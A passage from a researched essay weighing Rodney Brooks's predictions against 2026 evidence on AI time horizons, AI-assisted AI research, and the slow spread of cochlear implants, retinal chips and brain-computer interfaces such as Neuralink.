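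The doubling time seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The author could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend itself.

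Doublings also vary in difficulty, and some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked on the chart. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

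A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, he estimated a frontier time horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes of human work) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

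The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Naam converted scores from a general index of AI ability into time horizons instead of measuring them directly. He acknowledges objections that the index may be unsuitable, that some workplace tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which had not published comparable data, may be well ahead. Still, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models, which did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

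The most likely explanation is how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training process rewards the good ones, which works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's new tests fit this pattern. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, although Newsroom America reports that the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

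### AI that helps to build AI

Brooks doubted that AI would improve itself in a runaway feedback loop. There is now some evidence about this, because by 2026 AI companies were using AI in much of their own research.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that people remained involved even as AI automated parts of the work.

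A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people design and train its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could be doing a large share of the work that keeps progress on its existing trend without yet making that trend steeper. But "a major factor" doesn't quantify AI's contribution, and the October report is the more careful source.

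The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

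Mowshowitz also notes that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. When unreleased models are included, the acceleration looks more continuous. How gradual progress looks therefore depends partly on what companies choose to release, and a change that developers saw coming for months may seem sudden to the public.

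A twofold speed-up is still far short of Vinge's hard takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates whether AI will soon automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. Better models provide more research labour, which should produce better models, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If they run short of it, extra labour helps less and less. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that this shortage was already decisive, but it could still slow progress later.

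Models are also weaker at the parts of research that call for judgment. Newsroom America explains that companies find it hard to train a model to choose a new research direction because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models also did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, which takes judgment too. This weakness is compatible with a real speed-up at Anthropic, because a lab can gain a lot from fast engineering while people still supply most of the new ideas. For now, the feedback loop includes people, which is closer to Brooks's picture than to a machine improving itself alone, although progress is much faster than he expected.

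### Brooks after 2008

Brooks became more sceptical as AI improved. When IEEE Spectrum asked a group of experts in 2017 when computers would match the brain, he answered that it would take well over 100 years, and perhaps many hundreds, before machines were recognizably as intelligent and conscious as people. In 2008, his longest estimate for the four child-level abilities had been 100 years.

Brooks gave his reasons in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). One sin is assuming that an exponential trend will continue. The iPod's storage grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and at that rate a 2017 model would have had 160,000 gigabytes, which nobody needed. Another, which he had already criticized at the 2007 Singularity Summit, is imagining that superintelligence will arrive in an otherwise unchanged world.

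Confusing performance with competence is the sin that applies most directly to today's models. When a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume the person also knows roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee and whether you can eat one. Brooks wrote that a program producing the same caption had no chance of answering such questions. After ChatGPT appeared, he extended the argument to language models. In his view, they are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from producing a correct answer.

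The Frisbee example is out of date, since any current chatbot can answer those questions. The general warning has held up better. We can't assume that an AI model that proves a famous theorem can also count coffee mugs, as we could with a person. But the warning matters much less when something other than the model's fluency shows that the answer is right. A proof that passes a proof checker is correct regardless of what the system that wrote it understands, and much the same is true of a program that does its job.

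Programming is also where Brooks's assessment has most clearly become outdated. In his four-part series *Steps Toward Super Intelligence* (2018), he listed writing or debugging a computer program among seven things that were still very hard for AI. Others on the list, such as real manipulation with hands, are still hard. He also proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with jobs such as caring for an elderly person at home, which no robot can do yet.

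Since 2018, Brooks has published dated predictions and scored them every January. He did well with his forecast that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He accepts that large language models were it, although he had not expected them in particular. In his January 2026 scorecard, he predicted that robots would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

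Brooks's original date of 2030 has not yet passed. In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularize the term, disagreed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Legg gave a 50% chance of a "minimal AGI" by 2028, two years before the date Brooks originally thought likely and about a century before the one he gave in 2017. Brooks could still dispute that a minimal AGI counted, because he asked for consciousness recognizably like ours as well as intelligence, and researchers have no agreed way to test a machine for such consciousness.

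## Have people merged with machines first?

Brooks's second claim was that people would take machine parts into their bodies before anyone built a standalone superintelligence. Nobody has built one yet, so he could still be right about the order. But the devices he pointed to in 2000 have spread slowly. Nearly all of them restore a lost ability, while his forecast depends on devices that healthy people would want.

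### The devices of 2000, a quarter of a century on

Cochlear implants are so far the most successful neural prostheses, implants that replace or restore a lost function of the nervous system. According to *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (2022), a million people use them, or about one person in 8,000. In a quiet room, users recognize 70% to 80% of sentences on average. For people with an implant in one ear, that figure has hardly changed since the early 1990s, although better processing has helped them follow speech in noise.

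Most people who could benefit from a cochlear implant don't have one. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 2019 only 2.5% of profoundly deaf people worldwide had one, and no more than 20% in most rich countries. The figures are rough, because the researchers pieced together the number of implants from registries, internet searches and personal contacts. The lead author also works for an implant maker, which has an interest in showing unmet need.

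Money is only part of the explanation. Japan has universal public health care but a persistently low implant rate, and some places with few implants have no waiting list for adults. Fear of surgery puts people off, and many doctors don't know whom to refer. About 75% of people with the most severe hearing loss use hearing aids, which need no operation. The evidence from children is more favorable to Brooks, since in some countries nearly every eligible child gets an implant.

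Retina chips were just entering human trials when Brooks wrote. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025) reports a trial of PRIMA, a chip that surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Glasses project near-infrared light onto the chip, which converts it into electrical signals. At the start, everyone in the trial needed letters about 16 times the normal size. Researchers could test 32 of the 38 recipients a year later, and 26 of those 32 had improved by at least the equivalent of two lines on an eye chart. Half of the 38 had a serious adverse event, usually soon after surgery, and most of these early problems cleared up within two months. The improvement matters to someone who is going blind, but nobody with normal sight would want the implant.

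Powered ankles and computer-controlled knees are now commercial products, and they too replace something missing. Nobody has an internet implant. Brooks thought schools might "fairly soon" have to make pupils switch off such implants during exams, and he expected that not long afterwards they would be almost compulsory for anyone who hoped to do well. Schools do have to keep phones and smartwatches out of exams, but pupils can leave these at the door.

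### Words from the brain

Brain-computer interfaces have improved much more. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He was paralysed and could barely make himself understood. In 2023, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends, and language models turn the sounds into likely words.

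He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, compared with six or seven a minute when he used a head-operated mouse or an expert interpreter.

When he copied sentences from a screen, the best decoder got more than 99% of the words right. Ordinary conversation was harder. About 53% of his sentences came out exactly right the first time, he corrected another 13%, and he rated 26% as mostly correct.

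This is much faster than the five letters a minute that Nordmann reported for 2006. But the equipment is far from being a consumer product. Wires run through the man's skull to a cart of computers, carers need about 20 minutes to set it up each day, and he can't take it out of the house. The study also had only one participant.

Few other people have anything similar. BCI Intel (2026), an anonymous tracker, counted about 100 people with research implants of this general kind in March 2026. Ten of them had a device from Synchron, whose electrodes go in through a blood vessel. The tracker also lists more than 200,000 people with deep brain stimulators, but those devices treat illness. They send electrical pulses into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, tremor or epilepsy.

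Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the best-known company in the field. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive its implant in January 2024. A year later, three people had one and Musk planned 20 to 30 more operations in 2025, according to Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025). The total by January 2026 was 21, slightly short of that plan. Seven of them were at the London hospital group UCLH (2026). Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's figures, reports typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute from imagined finger movements. The company aims to reach 140, about the speed of conversation.

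In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had just over 30 participants by then. The number has doubled about every seven months on average since the first operation. At that pace, Neuralink would not reach a million people, the number with cochlear implants, until about 2035, and growth slowed in 2026.

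### Restoring abilities and adding new ones

*The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* describes a scale from restoring impaired abilities to expanding average human ones. The devices above are all at the restoring end. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* (2026) lists no studies for healthy people. Its active studies are for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment, and an upcoming one is for people with severe vision loss.

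Evidence of enhancement is thin. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for doctors, has an "enhance" category, but its examples are patients with ADHD or dementia. They use neurofeedback, in which they watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. Tsai, Akpan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement in older people*, reviewed research that included healthy people. Even if neurofeedback works for healthy people, it is a form of training that leaves them with no machine part.

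Research on memory comes closer. Horgan's 2008 article mentioned Theodore Berger, an engineer designing chips to imitate the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. Berger had suggested that such chips might one day let people upload expertise instantly. In 2018, he and Robert Hampson's team reported that stimulating the hippocampus with patterns based on each person's brain signals improved scores on memory tests by about a third. The volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The result suggests that an implant can improve a mental ability, at least in people whose memory may be impaired, but it falls far short of uploading expertise.

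Another, more basic obstacle is that existing interfaces depend on the person having intact brain tissue for the movement or speech they intend, as Serruya (2026) points out in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*. The device only reads the result of the brain's work. Serruya proposes a system outside the skull that would do some of that work itself, first for people who have had strokes. This is still only a proposal, but if it worked, it would be much closer to what Brooks had in mind.

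Brooks could reply that restoration comes first and enhancement follows. Companies can use medical trials to show that an implant is safe, and healthy people may want one once it works better than their own voice or hands. Contrary Research (2025) reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology is proven safe. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which wants to avoid surgery by having people inhale tiny particles. Laser eye surgery, another of Brooks's examples, shows that people will have an operation they don't strictly need if it is quick and safe. But 56 words a minute, though remarkable for a man who could barely speak, is well under half the speed of ordinary speech.

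### Whether a phone counts

The best defence of Brooks is that people have already merged with machines, without surgery. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave this idea a serious basis in 1998. They imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as automatically as other people consult their memories. They argued that if the notebook does the job of memory, it is part of his mind. A similar argument applies to a phone that holds someone's contacts, appointments and maps, and perhaps more strongly to an AI assistant that helps them plan and write.

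Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a similar view in 2017. He wrote in *The Merge* that the merge "has already started", because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He thought it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Hudson (2017) replied in *We're not in the merge* that he was fairly sure it hadn't begun.

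Brooks used a narrower definition than this one. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum about adopting technology into "our own heads and bodies". In 2000, he joked that he was missing the boat by carrying heavy glasses on his nose while everyone else had laser surgery. If glasses don't count as merging, neither does a phone in a pocket. Using a phone fits Vinge's intelligence amplification, which includes help from screens, much better than it fits Brooks's merger.

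The broad definition also makes merger less reassuring. An AI assistant on a phone is still a separate machine. It usually runs in a company's data centre, and the company can change it, withdraw it or set it to work without the user. If talking to it counts as merging, people can merge with a machine that later surpasses them, and Brooks's second claim would be true without supporting his third.

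### Merger as a plan for safety

Brooks expected people to merge with machines without setting out to, and to be safer as a result. Musk and Altman think people should do it deliberately. When Musk presented Neuralink publicly in 2019, he argued that even a benign AI would leave humanity behind, and that a fast enough connection to the brain would let people keep up. He has often complained that people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly through their thumbs.

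Altman wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise people might serve only as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. But connecting people to an AI doesn't give the two the same goals. People with implants could still disagree with the AI or with one another, and whoever controls an implant that sends signals into the brain would have a new way to influence the person who has it.

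Both men have put money behind the idea. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces. In January 2026, OpenAI joined a $252 million investment round in the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI promises a natural way for "anyone" to interact with AI, so it is aiming beyond patients. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since an easier way to use AI would help it sell AI.

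Neuralink's present product is still far from achieving the company's grand purpose. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, describes AI as fused right into Arbaugh's brain. The implant actually reads his intended movements so that a computer outside his head can move a cursor. That has let him play video games and chess again, which matters a great deal to him, but it does not make him better able to match an AI.

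### Bostrom's objection

Nick Bostrom argued against implants as a route to superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before Neuralink was founded. He starts with the risks of surgery, as Horgan did, and expects enhancement to be much harder than therapy. A paralysed patient may gain enough to justify the danger, but a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body, because the eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second and a large part of the brain is built to interpret them.

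He also argues that people think and learn only as fast as the brain can make sense of what it receives, so a faster connection to the brain would help little unless engineers also upgraded almost the whole brain. A device that could do that much of the brain's work would itself be an AGI, which doesn't need to be inside a skull. People also can't simply download knowledge, because each brain stores it differently.

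Card and colleagues' participant could control a computer with either his implant or an eye tracker, which allows a small test of the point about outside devices. The eye tracker was faster for selecting large squares on a screen, at 2.6 bits a second against 1.7, but the implant was faster for small squares, at 2.9 against 0.8. So an implant can beat the best alternative for a man who can't use his hands, but Bostrom's objection still looks right for most people, who can use theirs.

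It applies less directly to Musk's complaint, which is about getting information out of the brain. The speech implant decodes attempts to speak, so it can't go faster than the user can form sentences. In principle, an implant might pick up a thought before the person has put it into words, but that would require researchers to understand how the brain represents thoughts, the problem that Horgan described in 2008.

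### Staying a step ahead

Brooks's promise that people would stay ahead depends on how fast they adopt new technology and whether the brain holds the combination back.

Brooks was partly right about the mechanism. He said that people would use the same technologies that go into the machines, and the speech implant is built with one of them. Its best decoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and it was more accurate than the decoder it replaced. But the better AI didn't make the man think faster, and his biggest gain in speed, from about 30 words a minute to more than 50, came after he stopped trying to voice the words and only mouthed them.

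Adoption is even slower. A company can give a new AI model to all its users on the same day, whereas a new implant needs years of trials and then surgery for each user. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, they would grow about a thousandfold during a three-year trial. Software updates can improve an implant after surgery, but they can't add electrodes.

Chess shows that a person working with a machine can stop being useful as the machine improves. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone. Programs then became so good that a person who overruled one usually made its play worse. Work is less tidy than chess, and people still contribute judgment that AI lacks, including in AI research. But Brooks wrote that we would "always" be a step ahead, which requires people to keep adding something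 however good the machines become.

A more modest version of the argument is that merger would help people keep some control, even if they were no longer ahead. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will need to fuse with machines faster to keep their collective grasp on the world. That may be worth attempting, but it is very different from Brooks's assurance that we need not fear our machines, because it treats losing control as a real danger that people must speed up the merger to avoid.

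### Who would be left out

If only some people merged, the rest would have to worry about the altered people as well as the machines. Access to cochlear implants suggests who would be left out. Suazo-Díaz, Aedo-Sanchez and colleagues report in *Equitable access to cochlear implants* (2025) that fewer than 1% of candidates in low-income countries can get one. In the United States, an implant costs $40,000 to $60,000 without insurance, and poor, rural and minority patients are less likely to have one. These inequalities exist even though cochlear implants are a proven treatment that many governments pay for. Governments would have less reason to pay for an implant that made a healthy person cleverer.

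Others would refuse. Some Deaf people don't regard deafness as something to repair, and many healthy people would never want a company's hardware in their heads. Brooks still thought that human nature would lead to widespread adoption. His exam example shows how that might happen, because once enough pupils had an implant, the rest would need one to compete, whether or not they wanted it.
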